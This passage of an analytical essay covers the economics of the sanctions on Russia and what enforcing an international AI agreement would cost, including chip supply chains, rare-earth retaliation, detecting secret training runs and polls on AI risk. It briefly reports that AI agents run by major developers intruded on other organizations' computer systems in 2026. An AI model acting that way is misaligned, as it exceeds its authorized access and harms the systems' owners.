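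These figures overstate how well Russia's economy did. A tank adds to GDP when a factory builds it, even if it is destroyed at the front a month later. In 2025 the manufacturing branches involved in the war grew by 20 per cent and all the others together by 0.4 per cent. Also, 2022 should have been a boom year for an oil exporter. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Iraq and Kuwait grew by 6 to 8 per cent, as Itskhoki and Ribakova (2024) show in *The Economics of Sanctions*. (Ribakova had co-written the 15 per cent forecast.) Compared with those countries, Russia lost 7 to 9 percentage points of growth in 2022, which is much closer to what the forecasters expected. The comparison is rough, since it attributes the whole difference to the war and the sanctions.

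### How Russia adjusted

The first danger was a bank run. In late February 2022 the coalition froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves and removed several Russian banks from SWIFT. Russians queued to withdraw their savings, and the rouble fell from 75 per dollar to 143 by 3 March. The central bank more than doubled its interest rate, to 20 per cent. The government introduced capital controls, which stopped people from moving foreign currency abroad, and arrested protesters. Drezner quotes the economist Sergei Guriev as saying that "the central bank is backed by riot police". By April the rouble had almost returned to its pre-war level, according to *Russia* (2022) by the Vienna research institute wiiw, which still expected a deep recession.

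The controls held partly because foreign currency kept arriving. Energy prices were high throughout 2022, and the EU's ban on seaborne crude did not take effect until December. Russia's current account surplus, roughly the difference between what a country earns abroad and what it spends there, reached $238 billion, more than twice the previous record and equal to about four-fifths of the frozen reserves. The surplus helped pay for the war, but it did not show that the economy was healthy, because part of it arose from Russia being unable to buy the imports it wanted. Itskhoki and Ribakova add that the prospect of energy sanctions probably helped raise the price of the oil Russia could still sell.

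By the end of 2022, Russia had moved most of its energy sales to China, India and Turkey. India, which had bought almost no Russian oil before the war, was soon buying around 2 million barrels a day. These buyers demanded discounts, which peaked at about $30 a barrel, shrank to $10 by 2024 and were close to $30 again at the start of 2026. A $10 discount on all of the 8 million barrels a day that Russia exported before the price cap would cost Russia about $29 billion a year.

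The shadow fleet let Russia reach these customers without Western shipping or insurance, and by 2024 it carried over 90 per cent of Russia's crude exports. Itskhoki and Ribakova cite an estimate that the EU embargo and the price cap had together cost Russia $85 billion since December 2022, but that the monthly loss had shrunk a lot. They think the United States has had more success by sanctioning individual tankers, which makes the cap harder for Russia to ignore, though the US had not done this on a large scale by 2024.

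At home, the government replaced lost private demand with war spending. The war cost about $150 billion a year, or 8 per cent of pre-war GDP, and public spending was the biggest source of growth in 2023 and 2024. This worked while Russia had idle workers and factories. By 2025 it had very few of either, so more spending mostly raised prices, and the central bank set interest rates that averaged 19 per cent to contain inflation.

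Imports recovered too. At first they fell by almost half, even from countries that had imposed no sanctions. Companies there may have feared secondary sanctions, which are penalties on outsiders who trade with the target. When few penalties came, trade returned to its pre-war level in less than a year. Many Western goods now reached Russia through China, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan. In 2022 and 2023 Turkey became one of the main exporters of computer chips to Russia, although it doesn't produce them. Russia paid more for goods that came by these routes, so the value of its imports recovered more than the amount of goods it received.

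### Oil and gas

Russia could not redirect its gas in the same way. Over about three years, its pipeline deliveries to the EU fell by 127 bcm, while its exports to China rose by only 17 bcm and its LNG exports by 5 bcm, replacing about a sixth of the loss. Drezner expects that building the pipelines to send the rest elsewhere will take at least a decade. At the pre-crisis price of €20 per megawatt-hour, the gas Russia could not resell would have earned roughly €20 billion a year. Russia would therefore have found an EU gas embargo harder to evade than the oil embargo, though it earned far less from gas.

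Russia caused much of this loss itself by cutting off its customers in 2022. In that dispute Russia was the side applying economic pressure, and its experience was much like Europe's. It gave up a valuable trade to make European governments abandon Ukraine, but they kept supporting Ukraine.

### When sanctions hurt the target more than the sender

Itskhoki and Ribakova start from a standard result in trade theory. Let λ be the share of a country's spending that goes on its own goods, and ε the trade elasticity, a measure of how easily buyers switch between foreign and domestic goods. If all trade stopped, the country would lose this fraction of its real income:

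1 − λ^(1/ε).

Before the war, Russia imported about $300 billion of goods a year and had a GDP of about $1.85 trillion, so λ was roughly 0.84. The table shows the formula's results for a complete stop in imports and for a lasting fall by half, which would raise λ to 0.92. The elasticities are illustrative.

| Trade elasticity | Loss if imports stop | Loss if imports fall by half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 8.7% |
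| 2 | 8.3% | 4.4% |
| 4 | 4.3% | 2.2% |

Elasticities are lower in the short run, when firms have had no time to find substitutes. BOFIT's forecast of a 10 per cent fall, with imports halved, is close to the top right figure. The formula assumes a country's imports and exports balance, which Russia's did not in 2022, so the match may be partly luck. Even so, it suggests that the early forecasts were reasonable but proved wrong because imports recovered after almost halving.

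Trade benefits both sides, so cutting it hurts both. The larger economy should lose less relative to its income. The EU's economy was about ten times the size of Russia's, so a trade cut that cost Russia 4 per cent of its income should cost the EU about 0.4 per cent.

This favourable ratio did not hold for Russia, because Russia sold energy that Europe could not quickly replace and could buy much of what it needed from countries outside the coalition. Western economies produced over 75 per cent of world output during the Cold War and now produce less than 60 per cent, so a sanctioned country has more alternative trading partners than it once did.

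Financial sanctions can cost the sender less, because a banking crisis does far more damage to the target than the sender suffers from lost trade. They work best against a country that runs deficits, owes money abroad and borrows in foreign currency at home. Russia did none of these on a large scale. Sanctions in 2014 had already cut its government and larger firms off from Western lenders, which hurt at the time but left them with less Western credit to lose in 2022.

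### Timing and design

Itskhoki and Ribakova think the coalition combined its measures badly. Their argument is about the supply of foreign currency, which a country needs to pay its debts and stabilize its banks.

1. Freezing reserves and restricting banks reduces the target's foreign currency.
2. Refusing to buy its exports reduces it further.
3. Refusing to sell it goods has the opposite effect, because the target then has fewer ways to spend the currency it earns.

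In 2022 the coalition took the first and third steps almost immediately but delayed most of the second until the end of the year. Russia earned record export revenue but could spend little of it abroad, so the rouble recovered. An energy embargo in the first weeks, when Russians were emptying their bank accounts, might have turned the panic into a lasting crisis. Itskhoki and Ribakova call this a missed opportunity, and compare gradual sanctions to a vaccine because they help the target cope with later ones.

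Itskhoki and Ribakova's argument is persuasive about Russia but less so about the senders. An embargo hurts the target most when it is sudden, because the target has had no time to adjust, but neither have the senders. Drezner believes that sanctions on Russian oil in early 2022 would have been catastrophic for European economies. Estimates by Moll and colleagues suggest that this is probably too pessimistic, but they concern German gas rather than the world oil market. In the rule used earlier, both q and C were at their highest in March 2022. Itskhoki and Ribakova also concede that it is debatable whether any sanctions could have ended the war by themselves.

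An even earlier threat of sanctions might have done more. *Can sanctions deter wars?* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2026) finds that the 2024 package could have deterred the invasion. The paper models war as a failed negotiation in which each government knows how much it would lose from war but can only guess the other's losses. Talks are more likely to succeed when both sides would lose more. In the model, Ukraine's shift away from Russian trade after 2014 reduced its wartime losses by almost 2 per cent of consumption, and so raised the probability of war by more than five percentage points. A credible threat of sanctions offsets this by increasing what Russia would lose.

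Drezner doubts that any purely economic threat would have worked, because control of Ukraine had long been Putin's top priority. The model can't settle this, because it assumes that some payment acceptable to both sides always exists, and its key parameter is set so that war was impossible in 1995. If Putin would have refused any such payment, the simulation overstates what a threat could achieve. The model also assumes that Russia would have believed the threat, but Europe's record since 2014 gave Russia little reason to believe it.

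### Why great powers rarely give up territory

Drezner finds that states have almost never given up territory because of economic sanctions. Great powers are especially hard to coerce because they have the reserves to endure pressure for years. They also expect more disputes with the states sanctioning them, which under the sanctions paradox makes any concession more damaging. A government whose soldiers died taking land would also have to explain why it was giving the land back. Severe pressure has more often led to escalation. Japan went to war in 1941, and the United States moved from sanctions to force against Iraq.

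Countries weaker than Russia have also held out against sanctions. US sanctions crippled the economies of Iran and Venezuela and provoked unrest in both, but neither government made appreciable concessions. In Russia, polls in early 2023 found that a large majority of the public were unconcerned about the sanctions.

The historical record may understate what sanctions can do, because when a state drops its plans under threat, no sanctions are imposed and the success isn't counted. This is less of a problem for the Russian case. Putin invaded even though Western governments had threatened severe sanctions for months and his own economic officials had warned him that the costs would be high.

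### Weakening the war effort

Drezner still supports the sanctions, though he never expected them to drive Russia out of Ukraine. In his 2024 article, he says a fairer test is whether they have made it harder for Russia to fight this war and start others. Their record is better by that test, though hardly decisive.

Russia's public finances have deteriorated. The liquid part of its National Wealth Fund, which holds savings from oil and gas, fell from 6.5 per cent of GDP before the invasion to 1.8 per cent at the end of 2025. The government had planned a total deficit of 0.8 per cent of GDP for 2025 but ran one of almost 4 per cent. Federal oil and gas revenue fell by 24 per cent that year, according to BOFIT's *Russian economy lost steam in 2025* (2026), and the government raised value-added tax in 2026.

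Sanctions also hampered Russia's army, though they did not disable it, by making technology scarcer and more expensive. Between 70 and 90 per cent of the components in Russian weapons still come from coalition countries, so Russia has found no full substitute for them. Drezner thinks the sanctions have worked best at denying Russia machine tools and chips, since smuggling has not met its pre-war demand. But Iran has helped Russia build attack drones, and North Korea has sent large quantities of artillery.

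It is hard to say how much of the strain comes from sanctions. Drezner attributes more of it to the war, which has drained the labour force and the budget. Ukrainian drone strikes have damaged refineries, and the fall in oil revenue in 2025 was partly due to lower world prices. Still, a loss of $85 billion over less than two years is roughly $50 billion a year, a third of what Russia was spending on the war.

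None of this has forced Russia to stop the war. Its public debt is below 20 per cent of GDP, and BOFIT's *Russia’s growth slows further, government finances remain in the red* (2026) concludes that Russia has enough money and production capacity to keep fighting. Oil prices rose after the Iran war began, which brought Russia extra income. *Russia Settles for Stagnation*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, says this income cushions the budget but cannot restore access to foreign technology.

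"Weakening Russia" is also an easy aim to claim success for, because almost any damage counts as progress. A stricter test would compare Russia's forces with those it would have had without sanctions, but nobody can observe the second. Nor can anyone observe whether the sanctions have deterred other governments from seizing territory, as some hope.

Such a judgement can take years, as it did with Iraq. Drezner (2022), in *How not to sanction*, recalls that the sanctions of the 1990s looked like a disaster while they were in force, because Iraq never visibly complied. After the 2003 invasion, investigators learned that Iraq had abandoned its banned weapons programmes and that sanctions had helped keep it from rebuilding them. By then, the belief that sanctions were failing had helped make the case for war. Drezner concludes that senders who try to maximize pain without making clear demands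 invite this kind of failure.

### Willingness to pay and willingness to yield

European governments accepted considerable losses and Russia conceded nothing. These facts are compatible because a sender's willingness to pay and a target's willingness to yield are separate quantities. Let M be the most that a sender will pay, and k the harm that its sanctions do to the target for each euro they cost the sender. Let V be the value that the target places on holding out. The target yields only if

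k × M > V.

Suppose the sender will pay up to €100 billion (M), each euro it pays inflicts €1.50 of harm on the target (k = 1.5), and the target will endure up to €200 billion of harm (V). The sender can inflict only €150 billion of harm, so the target holds out. If both sides come to see the dispute as twice as important, the sender will pay up to €200 billion and can inflict €300 billion of harm, but the target will endure up to €400 billion. The target still holds out, even though the sender has shown twice as much resolve.

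Ukraine mattered greatly to both sides. By the mid-2020s Russia had suffered about a million casualties, according to an estimate that Mayer and colleagues use, and was spending $150 billion a year. A government that accepts those losses is unlikely to withdraw to save another $50 billion a year.

Instead of paying more, a sender can also try to raise k, the harm it does per euro. In the example, raising k from 1.5 to 2.5 would have been enough at the original stakes, since €250 billion of harm exceeds €200 billion. Against Russia, the most obvious way was to persuade or pressure China, India and Turkey to stop replacing the trade Russia had lost. The coalition made only limited progress with any of them.

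## What sanctions over an AI agreement would cost those who impose them

The sanctions on Russia did limited harm for each euro they cost the coalition, because other countries replaced much of the trade that Russia lost. A coalition enforcing an AI agreement might control goods that the target can't buy elsewhere, such as advanced chips. But the target might also control things the coalition needs, so the cost to the coalition would depend largely on who broke the agreement and how they retaliated.

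### Sanctions in the proposed agreements

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have only begun to negotiate about AI. They agreed in September 2026 to set up a safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military* (2026), and agreed in November on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Researchers have proposed much stricter agreements, some of which would use sanctions against violators.

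One of the most detailed drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Enforcement would escalate as follows.

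1. A member that suspects a violation notifies the suspected country, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself.
2. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, an Executive Council can investigate. If it finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, order the violator to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions.
3. Members can restrict trade and assets, ban visas or appeal to the UN Security Council.
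4. As a last resort, or in an emergency, members can sabotage, seize or destroy the violator's AI hardware.

Members could use these measures against each other or against outsiders. The draft also provides for export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, mainly against countries that stay out.

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the Executive Council would at first consist of the United States and China and would decide unanimously. Either country could therefore block a call for sanctions against itself, much as Hungary could block an EU sanctions package. Other members could still act without the Council, since the draft lets them use even force if there is credible evidence of a violation, subject to a later review. Members promise not to retaliate against the forceful measures in step 4, but the promise doesn't mention the sanctions in step 3. A sanctioned member could apparently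 respond by cutting off its own exports without breaking the promise.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) offers a second proposal, under which the states that control the chip supply could withhold the most advanced chips from "compute havens", countries that host unregulated AI development.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) finds two kinds of response to violations in earlier proposals. Members might impose sanctions or go to the Security Council, as with most treaties, or they might hold digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure and refuse to unlock it. Finke thinks that without such keys, the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations and would be "bound by only minor material factors". In effect, Finke predicts that nobody would impose sanctions severe enough to matter to the great powers.

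Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement as a whole would be costly for industry and financial markets. But they don't estimate what sanctions would cost those imposing them, either in their articles on sanctions or in the notes on those articles, and neither does Finke in his discussion of enforcement. A government considering a violation would want to know this cost, because it affects whether the others would carry out their threat of sanctions.

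### What the senders could lose

Countries that sanctioned a small compute haven would lose little more than some chip sales. They could lose much more by sanctioning the United States or China. They would give up revenue from whatever they refused to sell, and if the target retaliated by refusing to sell to them, they would also lose supplies that their factories may need. In 2022, Europe mostly faced the loss of supplies.

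Lost sales may be the smaller problem for chips. As long as other customers want more chips than manufacturers can produce, manufacturers can sell them the chips withheld from the target. Makers of chipmaking machines have fewer other customers.

The table shows which supplies those imposing sanctions might lose. The chip entries draw on MIRI's account of the supply chain. The rare-earth figures are from the International Energy Agency (IEA), as given in its *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks* and in Global Trade Review's *Rare earths need financing overhaul as China threat looms*. The times for data centres and AI models come from Finke.

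| Supply | Who controls it | How soon the senders could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | Nvidia (US) designs most of them and TSMC (Taiwan) makes most of them | Years, because they would need new plants |
| Machines that make the chips | ASML (Netherlands) | Years, because nobody else makes them |
| High-bandwidth memory | A few firms, mainly South Korean | Years, unless the remaining firms have spare capacity |
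| Refined rare earths | China, 91% | Years |
| Permanent magnets | China, almost 95% | Years |
| Cloud computing | Mainly US companies | About 4 to 12 months for a large data centre, if chips are available |
| AI models | The US leads and China is about 7 months behind | Quickly, with some loss of quality |

No country controls the whole chip supply chain. If the United States broke the agreement, countries that sanctioned it could lose access to Nvidia's designs, American data centres and the best AI models. But the United States would also have a lot to lose, because it would need Dutch machines and Taiwanese plants to keep making advanced chips. Forethought, a research group, argues that countries such as Japan, South Korea and Britain have some bargaining power over the United States because it needs their help to stay ahead of China.

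If China broke the agreement, the greatest danger would be to mineral supplies. Enlit World reports that exports of gallium, germanium, indium and antimony, which chipmakers or other AI-related industries need, are already restricted. By July 2026, yttrium, a rare earth that chipmakers also use, was so scarce outside China that prices for its oxide differed 150-fold, according to *中國稀土禁令發威！氧化釔驚現 150 倍價差，西方半導體與軍工臨斷鏈危機* (TechNews, 2026). *Japan is Just “Months” Away From Running Out of a Critical Rare* (Bleeker, 2026) reports that in October Japan had only months of yttrium left and the United States had no commercial plant to produce it.

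AI models look easier to replace. A company that lost access to the best American model could switch to one that is several months behind, which for many uses would be only a nuisance. Switching would be harder if the company also rented its computing power from American firms, because it would need somewhere else to run the new model.

An agreement to stop training larger models would also lower the cost of sanctions to the members imposing them, because they would already need fewer new chips than they do today. The expected cost of sanctions includes only what those members would lose beyond what they gave up by signing.

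### Why a chip plant differs from an LNG cargo

As with German gas, the loss from a missing input would depend on its share of the economy and on how easily people could replace it. Germany could replace most of its Russian gas within months because tankers were already carrying LNG around the world, and Europe could redirect them by paying more.

Paying more would not secure chips in the same way. If the only firm that can make a particular chip stops selling it, buyers have no other supplier to turn to. They would have to build a plant, which takes years, and equip it with machines that may also come from a single company. A shortage of a single input, such as memory chips or yttrium, can also keep a fully equipped plant from producing finished AI systems. Scher and colleagues think that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade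 or more to rebuild enough to develop superintelligence. A coalition that lost only one supplier should recover faster than that, but not as fast as Germany did.

However, a halt in chip deliveries would cause a shortage more slowly than a halt in gas deliveries. Power stations burn gas only once, so a shortage begins as soon as storage runs low. Data centres can use the same chips for years, and the shortage would grow as those chips wear out.

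The following calculation is purely illustrative, and all of its inputs are invented.

1. A coalition has a combined GDP of $20 trillion and spends 1 per cent of it on advanced computing.
2. The violator supplied 75 per cent of the coalition's new chips and now stops deliveries.
3. A fifth of the coalition's chips wear out each year. The remaining suppliers replace only a quarter of these, so computing capacity falls each year by 15 per cent of its original level.
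4. The formula used earlier for German gas converts this shortage into lost output.

The table shows the annual rate of loss at the end of each year, for two elasticities of substitution.

| Years since deliveries stopped | Computing capacity left | Loss if the elasticity is 0.1 | Loss if the elasticity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 0.4% ($70 billion) | 0.2% ($35 billion) |
| 2 | 70% | 2.3% ($470 billion) | 0.4% ($85 billion) |
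| 3 | 55% | 12% ($2.4 trillion) | 0.8% ($160 billion) |

Losses in the first year are small in both cases. After that, they depend on whether firms learn to manage with less computing before their chips wear out. Firms would probably become more flexible over time, which would bring the losses closer to those in the last column. The 12 per cent figure is therefore probably too high, for the same reason that estimates using the lowest elasticities exaggerated the danger to Germany.

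Germany's most dangerous period was the first winter, after which conditions improved, but in this example the danger comes later. A coalition might impose sanctions confidently and then weaken in its resolve in the second or third year, and a target that expected this would have reason to hold out.

The results also depend on how much the economy relies on computing. If the coalition spent 2 per cent of GDP on computing instead of 1, the second-year loss at the lower elasticity would rise from 2.3 to 4.2 per cent. The calculation leaves out the capacity the coalition would otherwise have added and any shortage of the ordinary chips used in cars and appliances.

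Governments can reduce their losses from sanctions by phasing them in, as the EU did when it gave refiners six to eight months to stop importing Russian oil. A similar delay would be risky in a dispute over AI, because a violator that already had chips could finish a frontier data centre before the sanctions took full effect. Finke notes that the fastest construction of one so far took about four months. Governments would therefore have to act almost at once, and would bear the full losses unless they had built up stocks or alternative suppliers beforehand.

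### China's rare-earth controls in 2025

China's dispute with the United States in 2025 shows how a supplier can retaliate against a major power. In April, China responded to American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths. Carmakers use some of them in magnets, and several had to cut or suspend production, according to the IEA.

On 9 October China announced much broader controls, covering five more rare earths, some processing technology and some battery materials. According to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures, easing key flashpoint in US-China trade*, they also applied to goods made in other countries if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1 per cent of the value. A manufacturer in Germany or Japan might therefore have needed Beijing's permission to export a product containing only a trace of Chinese material.

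The United States threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff. Three weeks later, Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed on a truce instead. The table shows its main terms.

| China | United States |
|---|---|
| Suspended the October controls for a year | Suspended for a year a rule extending its export controls to subsidiaries of listed Chinese firms |
| Promised general licences for rare earths and magnets | Lowered tariffs on Chinese goods from 57 to 47 per cent |
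| Promised to buy American crops and act against fentanyl | |

The American export-control rule would have added thousands of Chinese companies to the US trade blacklist, according to Global Trade Alert. This concession probably matters most to anyone planning to enforce an AI agreement, because export controls are among the main tools such an agreement would rely on. The tariff cut is weaker evidence that the rare-earth controls worked, because Trump presented it as part of an exchange that included action on fentanyl and soybean purchases, according to The Northern Miner's *China to suspend new REE export controls for 1 year*.

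The two governments also disagreed about what China had conceded. The White House claimed that China had in effect agreed to remove controls dating back to 2023, while Beijing announced only a suspension of the October rules (Kalwasiński, *The Trump–Xi meeting*, 2025). China kept the April licensing system, which was still in force in December 2026 (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026).

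China obtained these concessions by threatening to withhold a fairly small amount of trade. Fatih Birol, the head of the IEA, said that "vast amounts of economic value depend on relatively small volumes of critical minerals", according to SCI. The threat therefore cost China little in lost sales but could have cost its customers a great deal. In Drezner's model, an adversary that can threaten this cheaply should win moderate concessions, as China roughly did. Russia's gas cut-off cost Russia far more and still failed.

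The IEA estimates that the October controls, if China enforced them fully, would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. This figure measures how much production depends on the restricted materials. Reading it as a forecast of losses would repeat the mistake of assuming that a fifth less gas means a fifth less output. Still, carmakers stopped some production lines in 2025, so some of them had no substitute, at least in the short run.

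The American retreat also had limits. In November 2026, days before another summit, Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). Yet Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reports that later that month China extended its suspension of restrictions on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It had already extended the pause on the October rare-earth controls, but only until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). These short extensions let China keep the threat available during the talks.

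The dispute was mostly about trade, and the United States might fear an AI violation much more, so it is an imperfect guide to the costs the country would tolerate in response to one. But it shows that retaliation can quickly reach industries outside the original dispute. TechNews also links China's tighter controls in 2026 partly to its anger at the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan. A supplier can therefore put pressure on one member of a coalition at a time, as Russia did when it cut off gas to Poland and Bulgaria before Germany.

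### Who would bear the losses

Restricting rare earth exports in retaliation would mainly hurt manufacturers and their workers. Vehicles, other transport and electronics account for almost 85 per cent of the production that the IEA considers at risk, according to *Study*, an article from the US National Association of Manufacturers. The car industry outside China could lose up to $3 trillion, more than 40 per cent of it in the United States.

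Cutting off chips or cloud services would hurt a different group, including AI companies, their investors and the many firms that rent computing power. Countries outside the coalition could suffer too. In 2022 Europe outbid Asian buyers for LNG, and rich countries short of chips or magnets would probably outbid poorer ones for the remaining supply.

European governments softened the energy shock by borrowing to help households and firms pay their bills. This worked because gas was still available, though at a high price. If a carmaker can't buy magnets at any price, the government can pay the carmaker's workers while the production line is idle, but it can't restart production by spending more.

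Relief would also cost more over time. Germany spent about 1 per cent of GDP a year on energy relief in 2022 and 2023. In the illustrative calculation, covering half of the second-year loss at the lower elasticity would cost about 1.2 per cent of GDP, which most rich countries could manage for a while. Covering half of the third-year loss would cost 6 per cent.

Governments could get more for their money by paying for alternatives before a dispute begins, as Lithuania did with its LNG terminal. *Controlled scarcity* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the United States is already paying the company MP Materials to build a rare-earth supply chain outside China. Such projects are an expensive precaution if China never cuts off supplies, but they make each later threat less effective.

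Compensation between governments could matter as much as relief at home. A ban on selling chipmaking machines would fall heavily on the Netherlands, while a magnet shortage would hurt countries with large car industries. Each of these governments would have reason to ask for an exemption, as Hungary did over oil and Greece did over shipping. An exemption for the Dutch company ASML would be much more damaging than those, because it would let the violator buy the one machine that no other company can supply. The other members would do better to pay the Netherlands for its lost sales. They could work out the amount fairly easily from ASML's past sales, whereas few governments could predict what a magnet shortage would cost them.

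## Whether an AI violation would be feared as the invasion was

Members of an AI agreement would accept losses on this scale only if a violation frightened them enough. European governments acted within days of the invasion of Ukraine. A secret training run might be more dangerous, but governments would probably have much less to react to at first.

### Why governments moved quickly in 2022

Russian tanks crossed the border in full view of satellites, journalists and people with phones, and Putin announced the attack on television. Nobody needed an investigation to establish what had happened or who was responsible. The victims were also close by. More than two million people fled Ukraine in the first two weeks, most of them to EU countries.

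Most governments also agreed that the invasion was illegal. On 2 March the UN General Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to demand that Russia withdraw. The governments that imposed sanctions didn't have to build a new coalition, because most of them already belonged to NATO, the EU or the G7 and had coordinated sanctions on Russia since 2014.

Even so, they moved fastest where it cost them least, freezing Russia's reserves within days but taking months to ban most of its oil.

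### How a secret training run would compare

Suppose an agreement limits how much computing anyone may use to train an AI model, and one member secretly exceeds the limit.

| | Invasion of Ukraine | Secret training run |
|---|---|---|
| The act | Visible to anyone | Hidden inside ordinary-looking data centres |
| The culprit | Announced the attack | May deny it or blame a company |
| The victims | Millions of Ukrainians | Perhaps none until someone misuses the model or loses control of it |
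| The legal judgement | Conquest was already illegal | Only as clear as the agreement's definitions |
| The coalition | Existing allies | The other members, some of them rivals |
| Time to act | The war has lasted years | Perhaps weeks or months before training ends |

Detection would be the first difficulty. Satellite images can show a large data centre but not what its chips are computing. The accused country could say it was only running existing models for customers, or had trained several small models rather than one large one. Other governments would have to judge how likely that was.

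A calculation with invented numbers shows why they might disagree. Suppose an intelligence service raises the alarm in 80 per cent of cases where a country is cheating and in 10 per cent of cases where it is not.

1. Before any alarm, one government thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the country is cheating.
2. In 100 such situations, the country would be cheating in 5, and the service would raise the alarm in 4 of them.
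3. The country would be innocent in the other 95, and the service would raise a false alarm in 9.5 of them.
4. After an alarm, the chance that the country is cheating is therefore 4 / 13.5, or about 30 per cent.

Sanctions on an innocent country protect nothing, so the earlier rule must also include p, the chance that the violation is real. The stake must then be worth at least C / (p × q). The table uses the earlier example of a €40 billion cost (C) and a 10-point improvement in the odds (q).

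| Chance of cheating before the alarm | Chance after the alarm | Stake needed to justify sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | €5.35 trillion |
| 5% | 30% | €1.35 trillion |
| 20% | 67% | €0.6 trillion |

Three governments could therefore receive the same alarm, care equally about the danger and still disagree about sanctions. After the invasion, p was 100 per cent for everyone, and the stake needed would have been €400 billion.

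A second, independent alarm of the same quality would raise the middle government's estimate from 30 to 77 per cent, but waiting for one would give the violator time to finish training. If inspectors inside data centres reduced false alarms from 10 to 1 per cent, a single alarm would raise the estimate to 81 per cent, and the government would not need to wait for a second.

### How threatened people feel by AI

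Americans had new reasons to worry about AI in autumn 2026. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts that, over the previous few months, AI agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had intruded on other organizations' computer systems, and some industry leaders had called for slower development. The table gives the five national polls it compares.

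| Pollster, 2026 | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | Use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov, September | Companies should slow down or stop | 55% | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Companies should slow down or stop until their safety can be evaluated | 77% | | |
| AP-NORC, September | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
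| The Economist/YouGov, October | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 82% | 59% |

The CBS and Quinnipiac polls took place less than two weeks apart and offered similar choices, yet support for slowing or stopping was 22 points higher in Quinnipiac's, which tied the pause to evaluating safety. The samples may have differed in other ways, but many Americans seem more willing to accept a pause if it has a clear purpose and a possible end.

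Questions about catastrophe get even more varied answers. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent saw a real possibility of AI destroying humanity. But when The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 voters around the start of June, only 27 per cent thought extinction from AI was likely, according to Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. These answers are compatible, since someone who puts the chance of disaster at 10 per cent can be concerned about it without thinking it likely.

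Most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* But when Quinnipiac asked which danger concerned them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to do harm and 33 per cent chose autonomous agents. This could help a coalition, because a government that secretly trains a powerful model fits the fear of human misuse at least as well as the fear of autonomous AI. Job loss was the most widespread fear, at 64 per cent, in a late 2025 survey of nearly 52,000 Americans by Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models. People who mainly fear for their jobs would have less reason to support sanctions that might put those jobs at risk.

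Continental Europeans are less alarmed about AI on average than Americans and Britons. In a nine-country survey described in Dessewffy's *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (2026), 35 per cent of people in continental Europe said that AI already harms society, compared with 50 per cent of Americans and 46 per cent of Britons. Britons have also become more worried, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. However, in Public First's survey of six Western countries for Politico, 62.3 per cent of French people saw at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity. Markedly fewer Germans and Spaniards did, according to Loupia's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité* (2026).

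Between 41 and 45 per cent of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral about AI's merits or didn't know. Poles and Hungarians, who differ sharply over Russia, were about equally undecided about AI. Undecided people might make up their minds quickly after an incident, so these figures are weaker evidence against a future coalition than settled indifference would be.

### What people would give up

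Support for caution on AI is broad when pollsters mention no specific loss. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in December 2025 about 8 in 10 American voters preferred careful development to moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. But slower development is hardly a sacrifice for people who dislike where AI is going, and in the same poll 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

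The same is true outside the United States. In a spring 2024 survey of 11 countries, majorities in every country wanted an independent authority to regulate generative AI, from about 60 per cent in Italy and South Korea to more than 80 per cent in Britain (Sacchi and Buzzelli, *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*, 2026). An authority that supervises companies would cost most citizens very little, but sanctions imposed because a foreign government had broken a rule could leave them poorer or out of work.

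Opinion is more divided when a question mentions a loss. The Politico poll that found 63 per cent worried about humanity's destruction also found Americans split on whether to slow AI development if this might mean falling behind other countries. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes another Politico poll, which asked about a new data centre in the respondent's area. Support was 37 per cent when no price was mentioned, 23 per cent if the centre added $5 to monthly energy bills and 12 per cent if it added $50. The question was about paying for more AI rather than for restraining it, so the results can't be used to predict support for sanctions, but they suggest that even a small, definite sum can change many answers.

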